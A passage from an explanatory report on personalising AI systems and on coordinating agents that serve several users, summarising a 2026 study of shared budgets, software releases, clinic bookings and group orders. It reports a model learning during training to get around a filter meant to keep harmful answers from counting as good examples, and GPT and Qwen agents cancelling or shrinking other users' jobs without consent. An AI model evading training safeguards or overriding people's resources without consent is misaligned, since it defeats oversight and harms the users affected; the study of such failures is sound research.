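Respect for autonomy is a strong argument for letting people state what they want, but a much weaker one for rewarding whatever pleases them at the time. Omar might write in his instructions that he wants blunt criticism of his work, then press thumbs down whenever he gets it. A system that learns from his reactions will drop the criticism, and he can fairly complain about that. He would have no fair complaint if the system followed his instructions and kept criticising his work. Respect for autonomy doesn't settle every case, because people can also ask for things that harm them or others.

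Limits on what a model may learn are also hard to enforce. Williams and colleagues used a filter to keep harmful answers from counting as good examples, however much the user had liked them, but in the booking setting the model learned to get around it during training. Such limits therefore need separate checks on the model's behaviour, including its behaviour with small groups of users.

ChatGPT already lets parents manage some memory settings for a teenager's linked account. Turning off personalisation does not stop OpenAI from using limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even for adults.

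### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

Satisfying each user separately can leave users worse off as a group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving people who share something scarce. In one, a single coordinator agent acted for everyone. In the other, each person had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings. Researchers shared a budget for running AI models, programmers needed their changes tested before a software release, and urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic, where each booking displaced someone who then needed a new one. The fourth setting involved group orders and bookings, such as a shared food cart with a spending limit.

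The table shows how two of the five models performed. The budget and release figures are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
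| Shared budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group orders, one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes varied. With the shared budget, many agents never acted, especially in larger groups. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. In the group orders, someone almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had seen it in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases, often because it placed the order before reading its messages.

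GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per session, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Sessions where this happened usually achieved more in total, so a measure of the group's overall success can reward treating individual users badly. Paliskara and colleagues used a language model to judge consent and did not check its judgments against people's.

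Most of these failures could be fixed. When the researchers told the clinic's agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, success rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, higher than the coordinator had achieved without those instructions. They also reran failed group-order sessions. When the checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73.1 per cent of Opus 5's reruns succeeded, compared with 45.5 per cent when nothing was changed. Separate agents therefore do not necessarily do worse, but someone has to design the rules they share, and agents that meet by chance on the internet may have no such rules.

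The agents were all standard models that differed only in whom they served. The study does not test agents that had each learned from their own user's reactions. Such learning could plausibly make matters worse, because an agent that gains 1 point from Ines by making Omar lose 3 has still increased its reward. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that future work should train agents to consider other agents and their users, which would mean rewarding each agent for more than its own user's approval.

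A coordinator avoids this problem but needs a way to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Cobot had the same difficulty when it mixed the policies of everyone in the room. In the shared-budget scenarios, the researchers had assigned a value to every job, so they could calculate the best possible result and score the agents against it. A family that shares one assistant has no assigned values, so the coordinator can't look up whose wish is worth more if Ines wants a quiet evening and Omar wants to invite friends.
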